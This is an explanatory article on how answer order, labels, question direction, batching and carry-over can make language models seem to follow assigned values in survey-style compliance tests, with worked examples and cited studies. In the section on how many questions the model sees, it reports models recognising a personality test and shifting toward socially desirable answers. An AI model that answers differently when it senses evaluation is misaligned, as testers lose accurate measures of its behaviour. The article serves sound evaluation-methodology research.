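# How question order, answer labels and prompt position can mimic obedience in single-item tests of language models

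## What a single-item compliance test measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take their instructions as ordinary text. A company can instruct a model to put privacy ahead of speed, and a social scientist simulating a survey can tell it that it is a person who cares about tradition. The easiest way to check whether such an instruction had any effect is a single-item compliance test, which involves asking the model one survey-style question many times and counting the answers that fit the value.

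The count of fitting answers is hard to interpret. A model may give the fitting answer because of the value, because that answer came first in the list, or because it happened to be the word "yes". Questionnaire researchers have long known that details like these shift people's answers, and they shift models' answers too. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality tests to 13 small models and used the term "prompt artifact" for a shift in the answers that comes from changing a prompt without changing its meaning. The slightly broader term "presentation artefact" covers any change in answers that comes from a feature of the prompt with no relevant meaning, including the order of the options and the position of the value statement.

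Testing with one fixed form is still common. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, always puts the personal values immediately before the question and lists the options in the same order. It names both as limitations.

### Running the test

Suppose the prompt assigns the model a value with the sentence "You value thrift above convenience". The item, which is one question with its answer options, comes next: "Should the office keep laptops that still work?", with the options "yes" and "no". Keeping a working laptop saves money and replacing it saves bother, so "yes" fits the assigned value. The tester has to fix this scoring before collecting any answers, and someone could dispute it, since old laptops also cost money to repair. A form is one presentation of the item, with its particular wording, direction,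 labels and option order. The reversed form of this item is "Should the office replace laptops that still work?", for which "no" is the fitting answer.

Chat models receive text as a series of messages, each with a role. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever built the application, and the user message holds what the user types. OpenAI (2024) renamed the system role "developer" in the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but the older name is still common. A typical test puts the value statement in the system message and the item in the user message. The roles can affect the result because model developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

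The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from those probabilities, so the answer can vary between runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. In the rule given by *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026), each option's probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If "yes" has a probability of 70% at temperature 1, it has about 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. The same model with the same underlying probabilities can therefore produce quite different compliance rates, and a rate reported without its temperature means little. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude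 Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can fail if it sets the temperature at all.

Because each answer is a random draw, the tester repeats the question, normally in separate calls that share no memory. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, drew 50 answers for each form of a question. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 50 draws and about 2.6 with 300. Extra draws reduce only this sampling error, because every draw from one form carries that form's artefact. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million calls on twenty moral dilemmas and remarks that they "buy stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

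The tester then has to parse each reply, turning it into a "yes" or a "no", and the method used can change the results considerably. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer out of a model, across 32 million simulated responses. One popular method reads the probabilities of the first token, and another restricts the model's output to the valid options. Among the largest models, agreement between answers to differently labelled and ordered versions of the same options was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with restricted choice, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the sensitivity to labels and order that a tester finds comes partly from the parsing method.

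Replies that fit no option also complicate scoring. Tjuatja and colleagues asked again until they got a valid letter, which is reasonable but removes hedges and refusals from the count. If a model hedges more often without the value than with it, the two compliance rates describe different subsets of its replies. When the order of the options varies, the parser has to track it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), for example, the options labelled 1 and 2 swap at random from call to call, and the parser translates each returned number back into the option it stood for.

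The compliance rate is the share of valid answers that fit the assigned value. Alone, it is weak evidence that the value had an effect, since a model might keep the laptops anyway, so testers usually compare it with a run without the value. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) scores a value prompt by the change from the model's default response. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a prompt without a persona as many times as the survey had participants. What the comparison run leaves out can vary. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), the plain prompt also lacks the instruction to answer from a persona's point of view, so the two runs differ in more than the persona's content. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* treats giving no information and declaring a neutral preference as separate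 conditions.

### A test with 57 items, and what one item loses

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince of Lancaster University assigned values by prompt and scored the answers on a full questionnaire. They used Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones, such as power and universalism, conflict. The questionnaire was a revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 57 statements that yield scores on 19 narrower values.

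The model, GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1, received all the statements in one prompt and rated each from 1 to 6 for how well it matched an assigned persona. Each value had a forward persona, such as "an individual who values power, characterised by dominance, riches, certainty", and a reverse persona, who "does not value" it. The researchers ran each persona 300 times, including a control described only as "a neutral individual". When a reply did not contain 57 usable numbers, they logged the error and sent the prompt again.

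Forward personas scored higher than the neutral one on their target values, and reverse personas scored lower. A fixed bias toward high numbers could not produce both shifts. The word "not" could produce the lower scores if it reduced every rating regardless of the statement, and the other items help check for this. The reverse-power persona scored close to the forward personas on benevolence and universalism, as the theory predicts, so its ratings had not fallen on every item. The ratings of the reverse-achievement persona, whose descriptors were "state, incapable, stupid", apparently had fallen overall, to the bottom of the scale for nearly everything. Hyland and colleagues count it as a failed induction. But its achievement score was far below the neutral persona's, as intended, so a test with a single achievement item would have recorded excellent compliance.

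A single-item test also loses the benefit of averaging across items. If the compliant answer is "yes" on some items and "no" on others, a pull toward "yes" raises compliance on some and lowers it on the rest, so much of the effect cancels. This works only if the questionnaire includes both kinds of item. In the Lancaster prompt, a 6 always meant "very much like", so a pull toward high numbers would have added up across items. With one item in one form, nothing cancels and the whole pull affects the compliance rate.

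Several items also allow a check of internal consistency, but the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, needs care with models. It measures how strongly the answers to items on the same scale rise and fall together, from near 0 when they are unrelated to near 1 when they are closely related. Hyland and colleagues took 0.60 as the threshold for acceptable consistency. Sixteen of the 19 scales met it when all the statements were in one prompt, but none did when each statement was in its own isolated prompt, where most values were close to zero. They concluded that surrounding context is important for coherent answers.

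A low alpha can also result from asking each item in an isolated call. Alpha depends on some runs scoring high across all items and others scoring low, but nothing in isolated calls with identical instructions would raise or lower a whole run's scores. Alpha would then be near zero even if the model's average answers were perfectly consistent. A better check for isolated calls is whether the average answers to different thrift items, about laptops, leftovers and train tickets, all move in the expected direction. Neither check is possible with only the laptop item.

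### Splitting the ballot

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments as a standard way to find out how much a question's form matters. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), from the American survey organisation NORC, describes the method. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two halves, show each half a different version of the question, and compare the answers. NORC did this with a question on sexual orientation whose options began with "Lesbian or gay" for one half and "Straight" for the other. In January 2019, Pew Research Center asked half its respondents about the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half about "good jobs". Because chance alone decides who sees which version, researchers can generally attribute a difference in answers to the version rather than the people.

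The method also works for the order of whole questions. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about Al Gore first.

Tjuatja and colleagues applied the design to models by comparing answers to an original and a modified form of each question. This is easier with models in one respect, because the same model can answer both forms in separate calls, which removes the need for two comparable groups of people. But the model has to stay the same, and a company can change a hosted system from one week to the next. Huang treats the model version and the serving date as part of what a test measures. It is sensible to interleave the two forms instead of running all of one and then all of the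 other.

### A simple additive model

The laptop item has two directions, keep and replace, and two option orders, so it has four forms. A rough model of the compliance rate on each form needs three quantities. S is the stance, which is how the language model leans on the content once the word and position pulls balance out. W is the word pull, a tendency to choose "yes" whatever it means in the question. P is the position pull, a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. Either pull can be negative.

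| Question | Option order | Fitting answer | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the laptops? | yes, no | "yes", in first place | S + W + P |
| Keep the laptops? | no, yes | "yes", in second place | S + W − P |
| Replace the laptops? | yes, no | "no", in second place | S − W − P |
| Replace the laptops? | no, yes | "no", in first place | S − W + P |

The stance, S, is the average of the four rates. The pull of the wording, W, is half the gap in average rate between the keep forms and the replace forms. The pull of answer position, P, is half the gap in average rate between the forms with the fitting answer first and those with it second. A tester who runs only one form gets a single rate that combines S, W and P, and can't separate them. A rate of 80% on the top row could come from a stance of 80% and no pulls, or from a stance of 50% and pulls that add up to 30 points.

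This is Huang's decomposition, except that the pulls there are twice as large as W and P. When "yes" and "no" are the only answer words, W also includes any preference for affirming, which can be separated out only with neutral labels. The model also assumes that the pulls add. The table allows a partial check, because if they do add, the two forms with "yes" first and the two with "no" first should both average S. There is reason to doubt that they add. Schwager and colleagues varied five components of a prompt together and could not assign much of the variation in answers to any one of them, because the components interacted.

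### Why subtracting a run without the value is not enough

It is tempting to skip the four forms, run a single one with and without the value statement, and subtract. Whatever pull the form exerts would be present both times and would drop out. Write the rate with the value as S₁ + W₁ + P₁ and the rate without it as S₀ + W₀ + P₀. The difference is then

(S₁ − S₀) + (W₁ − W₀) + (P₁ − P₀).

Only the first bracket concerns thrift. The other two are zero if the value statement doesn't change the pulls, which isn't guaranteed. A human respondent exists before the questionnaire, but in a test of a model, as Schwager and colleagues point out, the same prompt both defines the respondent and measures it. Suppose that any personal instruction in the system message makes a model more agreeable, so that it says "yes" more often both to keeping the laptops and to replacing them. On the keep form, subtraction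 would count the whole increase as thrift.

How often this happens is unclear. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that several models changed their choices when the culturally expected answer moved between options A and B, and suggests that option order can interact with how a particular model follows instructions. By contrast, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports similar order effects whether a small model got its persona from the prompt or from extra training, and attributes them to the underlying model. If that held generally, subtraction would be safer than the algebra suggests. But the result comes from one small model, and both conditions included a persona. A tester can find out only by running the balanced forms both with and without the value.

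The subtraction fails even when susceptibility is constant, because a rate cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Huang handles this with an S-shaped curve, in which the probability of the fitting answer is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The value of x is (θ + m)/s on a form that favours that answer and (θ − m)/s on a form that works against it. Here θ is the stance on a scale from −1 to +1, m is the strength of the pull, and s sets how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other.

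Suppose m and s are both 0.2, and the value statement moves θ from 0, an exact tie, to 0.8. The compliance rate rises from 73% to 99% on the favourable form, a gain of 26 points, and from 27% to 95% on the unfavourable form, a gain of 68. The change in stance and the size of the pull are the same in both cases, yet a tester using the favourable form would report a modest effect and one using the unfavourable form would report a huge one. With the value statement in place, the two forms differ by only 4 points, so the model would seem almost unaffected by presentation.

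Rates near 0% or 100% are common. In a pilot with a small open model, Kang found that forced yes/no answers were almost deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. A flat result can then be hard to interpret. Huang found little apparent yes-no bias in both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT model was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where any pull would have shown, so it was robust. Gemini was close to a tie on only three, and based on the fit, Huang attributes its flat result to two large pulls in opposite directions.

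The ceiling also hides the effect of a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) proposes this as one reason why attempts to strengthen a value work less well when the model already scores high on it, as with benevolence. The laptop item could easily have this problem, since many models would keep a working laptop without being told to be thrifty. If a model already answers "yes" 98% of the time without the value statement, adding the statement can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. The tester then needs a harder choice, perhaps about laptops that still work but take five minutes to start.

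## The order of answer options and of questions

The order of answer options and the order of questions can each change what a model answers. Option order is the bigger concern for a single-item test because it affects any closed item, even one that stands alone in its prompt. Question order matters when a tester puts several questions into one prompt or conversation, which is cheaper than sending each one separately.

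### Telling a place from a letter

The laptop item could use lettered options instead of "yes" and "no", for example "What should the office do with laptops that still work?" with the options "A. Keep them" and "B. Replace them". A model that answers "A" for reasons unrelated to thrift may favour the first position or the letter A. Survey researchers call a preference for early options primacy and a preference for late ones recency. With ordinary lettering, the first option is always A, so these terms don't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for its letter.

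Swapping the two answers to get "A. Replace them, B. Keep them" moves "keep" to second place and to the letter B at the same time, so it can't separate the pull of first place (P, as in the additive model above) from the pull of the letter A (L). To separate them, the tester has to move the letters independently of the contents, which adds two odd-looking forms in which B stands above A. The last column gives made-up rates for a stance of 60%, a P of 6 points and an L of 12 points.

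| Place of "keep" | Letter of "keep" | Compliance rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | S + P + L | 78% |
| First | B | S + P − L | 54% |
| Second | A | S − P + L | 66% |
| Second | B | S − P − L | 42% |

The stance is the average of the four rates, 60%. P is half the difference between the average rate when "keep" comes first (66%) and when it comes second (54%), or 6 percentage points. L is half the difference between the average rate when "keep" is labeled A (72%) and when it is labeled B (48%), or 12 percentage points.

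A tester who used only ordinary lettering would see 78% and 42%. Those also average 60%, so a tester who only wants the stance doesn't need to move the letters. These two rates show that the pulls add up to 18 points, but not how much each contributes. The split matters if the pulls oppose each other. With a P of −12 and an L of 12, both ordinary forms give 60%, and order seems to have no effect. If the tester later replaces the letters with bullet points, L disappears and the rates become 48% with "keep" first and 72% with it second.

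Older evidence suggests that the letters labelling answer options often matter more than the options' positions. According to *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice knowledge tests and measured how much their success varied with the letter of the correct answer. Moving the letters to other positions made little difference to this variation. Removing them cut it from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small model. Falcon kept almost half of its variation without letters, so letters can't have been the only cause.

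The favoured letter also differed between models. On 1,000 balanced questions, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo picked C most often, at 32.3%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, also cited in the *GYROval* review, found a leaning towards "A" across 43 models that persisted when they randomised the order of the options. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between an option's letter and its place still applies, and newer studies don't always make it.

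Kang's 2026 audit put a short key above each question. The key read "A = A few" then "B = Many" in one version, and "A = Many" then "B = A few" in the other. The swap changed the answers considerably, which Kang calls a label effect. But A was always on the first line of the key, so a preference for whichever meaning came first would have produced the same result.

### The last option in the World Values Survey

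The largest test of option order on opinion questions found that models tended to favour options towards the end of the list. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on 62 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social, political and religious values. They made ten kinds of change to the wording and the answer options, which produced 167,400 simulated interviews, or 300 for each pairing of item and model.

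All nine models chose the last option disproportionately often. The effect was up to 20-fold in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model was still sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes made at once. An expanded version from 2026, which Kang cites, covered 18 models and 334,800 interviews and found the same bias in almost all the models.

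When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed a list of options, they kept the numbers in their usual order, so the last option always had the highest number. The result could therefore reflect a preference for the last position, for high numbers, or for both. Whichever explanation is right, the consequence is the same for a tester who numbers options in the usual way.

One group found a leaning towards "A", normally the label of the first option, and another found a leaning towards the last option. Both could be right, because the groups used different models and different ways of reading off the answer, and a model can favour the letter A and late positions at once, as in the example where P and L cancel. Research on people doesn't settle which direction to expect. According to Didenko and colleagues, that research links primacy to reading the options and recency to hearing them, and the explanation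 doesn't carry over directly to a model processing text. They regard the size of option-order bias as well established and its direction as disputed. A tester therefore has to measure the direction for each model.

### How a fixed order produces apparent obedience

Suppose a model has no preference about the laptops but picks whichever option is printed last 75% of the time. If the tester always prints "keep" last, the compliance rate will be 75%, and the tester might report that the model usually follows the instruction to be thrifty. If "keep" were always printed first, the rate would be 25%, and the same model would seem to defy the instruction.

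Assigning the opposite value as a check can make the problem worse if the answer order stays fixed. Suppose that, without any order effect, a model would choose the answer that fits the assigned value 70% of the time, whether that value is thrift or convenience, and that printing an option last adds 15 points to its share. If "keep" is always last, compliance is 85% when the prompt assigns thrift but 55% when it assigns convenience, because the fitting answer is then "replace", which comes first. The whole 30-point gap comes from the order of the options, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model accepts thrift readily and resists convenience, perhaps because of its training.

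Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Suppose two models would each choose the answer that fits a given stance 60% of the time if order had no effect, but one favours the first option by 15 points and the other favours the last by 15. If the fitting answer always comes first, the first model scores 75% and the second 45%. Didenko and colleagues describe this as a constant offset for each model. Asking more questions removes the offset only if the fitting answers appear equally often in each position.

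The same doubt arises when researchers train values into a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that reflected each group's view. Among answers that match either group's majority, their agreement score is the share that match one particular group's, so 0.5 means no preference.

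The first stage of this training taught the models to reply with an option number. In principle, a model could appear to favour a party when it had only learned to favour the number that party's answers often had. Reversing the contents of the options while leaving the numbers in place shows which of the two the model follows. On questions with two options, a model that scored 0.9 by following numbers would fall to about 0.1, while a model that followed the contents would stay at 0.9.

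Liu and colleagues also had their trained models answer ordinary tasks with no opinion questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the political leaning whether the task used numbered options, lettered options or free text. Liu and colleagues point out that numeric labels alone can't explain this.

The instruction that tells the model how to reply also puts the options in an order, though this is less obvious. Kang's system message requires exactly one word, "Yes" or "No", always in that order. A tester who reverses the printed options but leaves such an instruction unchanged has reversed only one of the two lists. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, avoids this by writing two system messages with the answer words in opposite orders and averaging the results.

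### Earlier answers and the next one

A language model computes each token from all the text before it. When a tester asks five questions in one conversation, the fifth answer depends on the four earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The earlier questions might suggest a topic or purpose, and the earlier answers might lead the model to keep to the same position even though nobody has asked it to be consistent.

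Armstrong isolated how a model's earlier answer affects its next one in 22 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong used six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", which gave 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about the same subject. For each pair, Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own reply to the first question and then asked the second. The two versions of each conversation differed in exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

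Armstrong calls the size of the difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A coupling of 1 raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6% because of the ceiling described earlier.

The earlier answer changes the model's internal activations, and much of the effect depends on a single direction in those activations that all the topics share. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions). This is good evidence that carry-over is a general mechanism and doesn't depend on particular facts about chess.

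An earlier answer doesn't always push the next one towards agreement. Answering "yes" to whether chess is a sport might reasonably make a model less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But the direction also varied between models in ways that had little to do with meaning. Armstrong pushed the activations a fixed distance towards "yes" and recorded how often the next answer moved towards "no". It did so for at most 21% of questions in three base models, which had no instruction training, for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts, and for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

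In that last model, changing only the system message reversed the sign of the circuit that reads the trace. In compliance tests, testers usually put the assigned value in the system message, so carry-over might differ between the run with the value and the run without it. Subtracting one result from the other would then not remove all of the carry-over. Armstrong's system messages cast the model as a survey respondent or an assistant, so it is unknown whether a value statement can also reverse the sign.

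Carry-over can also spread an option-order artefact from one item to the next. If a model answers "yes" to the laptop item only because "yes" came first, that answer can shift its reply about train tickets, even if the tester has balanced the train item perfectly. Fifty answers collected by repeating one item within a single conversation aren't independent draws either, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

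### The QQ equality

If item order changes the answers to two questions, one can ask whether the changes balance. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is a test of one kind of balance. It comes from a model of human judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, though nothing in the test itself requires quantum theory. Call the questions A and B, and write p₁ for probabilities when A comes first and p₂ for probabilities when B comes first. Then

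q = [p₁(A yes, B no) + p₁(A no, B yes)] − [p₂(A yes, B no) + p₂(A no, B yes)].

Each bracket is the probability that the two answers disagree. The equality holds when q is zero, so disagreement is then equally common in both orders. In the 1997 Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore, 68% of respondents called Gore honest when his name came first and 60% when it came second, while Clinton's share was higher when his name came second. Yet the two answers disagreed in 22.1% of interviews in one order and 22.5% in the other. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 sets of human data.

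The test can miss a model's tendency to repeat its first answer. Suppose question A is "Should the office keep laptops that still work?" and question B is "Should staff take the slower, cheaper train?" When asked first, A gets 80% "yes" and B gets 40%. Half the time, the model answers the second question by repeating its first answer, and otherwise it answers the second question as if it stood alone. Kang proves that this kind of repetition always satisfies the equality.

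| Order | Both yes | Laptops yes, train no | Laptops no, train yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops first | 56% | 24% | 4% | 16% |
| Train first | 36% | 24% | 4% | 36% |

The answers disagree 28% of the time in both orders, so q is zero. But when each question comes second instead of first, "yes" to the laptops falls from 80% to 60% and "yes" to the train rises from 40% to 60%. A tester who took the zero as a sign that order didn't matter would miss both 20-point shifts.

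Now suppose the model repeats itself half the time after a "yes" but never after a "no". Disagreement becomes 32% with the laptops first and 52% with the train first, and q is −0.20. A nonzero q can therefore be a sign that the model repeats one answer more often than the other, but other mechanisms can produce the same value, so q doesn't identify the cause.

Kang tried the test on 18 pairs of questions with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, reading the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. With a tolerance of ±0.02, 13 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it. Kang warns against drawing strong conclusions from these counts because almost all the pairs were saturated, Kang's term for the near-deterministic answers described earlier. Seven of eight pairs were still saturated when Kang asked the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey.

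A saturated answer tends either to stay the same or to flip completely, so q may jump from nearly zero to an extreme. For one pair, switching to the survey-respondent wording moved q from −0.01 to −1.00. For the Clinton and Gore pair, q was −0.56 when A stood for "yes" and 0.92 when A stood for "no", so the average, 0.18, is far from both values. Swapping the meanings of the letters changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used letters.

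Kang doesn't claim that larger models behave the same way, but the caveat applies to any order test. A tester should check that the answers vary enough to show a moderate shift, then report both q and how far each answer moved.

### How many questions the model sees

The number of questions in a prompt can matter even if their order doesn't. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five personality test in batches of different sizes, with a new chat session for each batch. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, which on this test means higher scores on traits such as conscientiousness and lower scores on neuroticism.

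When Salecha and colleagues increased the number of questions per batch from one to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Averaged over the five traits, the shift was 1.20 standard deviations of the human population, which is very large. Shuffling the questions had a minimal effect, so their order explained little of the shift. Reversing the wording of every item reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations, so a general habit of agreeing couldn't fully explain it either.

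They attribute the bias to the models responding to signs of being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test more than 90% of the time when shown five random items. Announcing the test in a prompt with only one question shifted GPT-4's answers about as much as showing it five questions together. These models are several generations old, and the effect sizes may be different now. But there is little reason to expect the effect to weaken as models get better at recognising tests, and the larger and more recent models in this study showed more bias.

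If keeping an old laptop sounds responsible, a model might answer "keep" more often when the laptop question appears among twenty questions about thrift than when it appears alone, whether or not the prompt included an instruction to be thrifty.

An early study had more reassuring results. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item personality inventory in 2,500 settings, which combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two scale directions. The items came in random order, 17 to 27 at a time. Only seven of 135 comparisons between average scores showed a difference of more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale. About 3% of the runs were outliers, nearly all in Arabic or Chinese with a descending numbered scale, where 1 meant "strongly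 agree".

This null result is weaker evidence about a single item than it seems. Huang and colleagues shuffled the items in every run, so they had no fixed sequence to compare with the shuffled ones. They also never showed an item alone, so they couldn't have seen the change that Salecha and colleagues found between asking one question and asking 20. Their scores average eight to ten items, some worded in opposite directions, so many biases in individual answers can cancel out.

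The spread of the scores is also less reassuring than the averages. Across the settings, each trait had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Huang and colleagues count this as stability, but the human figure measures differences between people, while the model's figure comes from one model answering the same inventory in different forms. Changing the form moved GPT-3.5's scores almost half as far as people's scores differ. The study does support averaging over many varied forms and items, which a single-item test in one form doesn't do.

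### What asking the item alone removes

Sending each item alone in a fresh conversation prevents carry-over from earlier answers. It also prevents the model from inferring anything from neighbouring questions, including that it is being tested, which a batch of similar items can suggest. Item order then has no effect, so the QQ equality does not apply. This is the simplest remedy for question-order effects if the tester can afford the extra calls.

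Asking each item in a fresh conversation does not remove the effect of option order. A model that favours the last option will favour it every time, however many calls the tester makes. Any bias towards a particular letter or towards "yes" also remains. So does the effect of a prompt that introduces the item as part of a personality survey, which was enough to shift GPT-4's answer to a single question.

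A fresh conversation can also contain more than the test item. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* put each of its 193 survey questions to the model separately, but the system message included a sample question about whether carrot cake is tastier than chocolate cake, with a sample answer. As printed in the paper, that answer is "4: Agree strongly", although the sample's list of options gives 4 to "Strongly disagree". Each survey question therefore followed another question and its answer. If a sample is necessary to get usable replies, the tester can vary which answer it shows.

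If the items have to stay together, for instance because the tester wants to know how a model behaves midway through a questionnaire, the tester can measure the carry-over. Kang's method is to write each possible first answer into the conversation, ask the second question after each, and weight the results by how often the model gives each first answer. In the example with symmetrical repetition, the model says "yes" to the train 70% of the time after a "yes" about the laptops and 20% of the time after a "no". Since 80% of its first answers are "yes", the overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. The model says "yes" 40% of the time when the train question is asked alone, so the earlier question and answer account for 20 percentage points.

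## The direction of the question and its answer labels

If the thrifty answer is always "yes", a model that tends to say "yes" will look thrifty. To correct for this, testers usually reverse the item and ask again. They can reverse three different things, and each reversal detects a different habit.

Reversing the question in the laptop item changes "keep" to "replace", which makes "no" the thrifty answer. Reversing a scale keeps the question but renumbers the answers, so "strongly agree" moves from 5 to 1. Swapping neutral labels also keeps the question, but A means yes and B means no in one version of the prompt, and the other version switches them.

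Reversing the scale will reveal a model that always picks high numbers, and swapping the labels will reveal one that always picks A. Neither change will reveal a model that agrees with whatever the question proposes, because it can find the agreeing answer wherever the tester puts it, so only reversing the question will detect this bias.

In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, models said whether they approved of or opposed a course of action, rated the same courses on scales running in both directions, and answered with letters whose meanings were swapped. In the ratings, the direction of the scale accounted for about 20% of the variation between equivalent forms, and its interaction with the question's wording accounted for another 25%. Changing the scale from 0–10 to 0–100 accounted for only 2% to 3%.

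### Acquiescence, and forbidding what one would not allow

Acquiescence is the tendency of people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. The most common explanation is that people agree to be polite and to avoid the awkwardness of contradicting whoever wrote the questionnaire. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, consider another possibility, that people say "yes" because they hear it more often. If so, language models should have the same bias, since they learn from the distribution of words in text.

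People don't always lean towards "yes", though. In a wording experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. 62% of respondents said no when asked whether the United States should allow them, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Acquiescence would have produced the opposite result, with more support for a ban when "yes" meant a ban. The usual explanation of this forbid/allow asymmetry is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people with mild objections say "no" to both questions. The additive model would count this as a pull towards the word "no", even though it comes from what the questions mean.

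### A reported pull towards "no"

Braun tested five models for acquiescence, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on nine classification tasks based on legal texts. Seven tasks were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. A neutral version of a question might ask what kind of clause a text was and offer "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Another version, "Don't you agree", is ambiguous because "yes" and "no" can each express agreement. Braun sent each question as an independent request at temperature 1.

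In English, all five models chose the first option less often when the choice between two options became a yes/no question. Answers equivalent to the second option rose by between 31% and 203%. Braun also reports that four of the five models answered "no" more often to the "disagree" version, where "no" amounts to agreement, and concludes that models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

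The published English counts don't fully support that conclusion. Every percentage in this table is a share of answers in favour of the first option, whichever word expressed it:

| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?", answered "yes" | "Do you disagree?", answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
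| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A pull towards "no" should lower the "agree" column and raise the "disagree" column, but both columns are lower than the neutral one for every model. In four models the "disagree" column is much lower than the "agree" column, which suggests a pull towards "yes" of 10 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o shows almost no pull either way. The instruction always listed "Yes" before "No", so the apparent pull towards "yes" could also be a pull towards whichever answer comes first.

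The discrepancy comes from the baseline. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of second-option answers to the neutral question, but answering "no" to the "disagree" question means choosing the first option. If GPT-4o had been perfectly consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,129 times, 68% more than its 1,265 second-option answers, and this difference would have counted as a bias. It actually answered "no" 1,476 times.

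The data show that turning a choice into a yes/no question can sharply reduce how often a model endorses the same option. Braun notes that the study used only legal texts and one wording per condition.

### The pull differs between models

Later evidence doesn't support a general pull towards "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another, for example whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. Because these questions have correct answers, the researchers could measure each model's lean by subtracting its accuracy where "no" was correct from its accuracy where "yes" was correct. The difference was −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so two models from the same company leaned in opposite directions. Across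 all 29 models, it ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with small models at both extremes.
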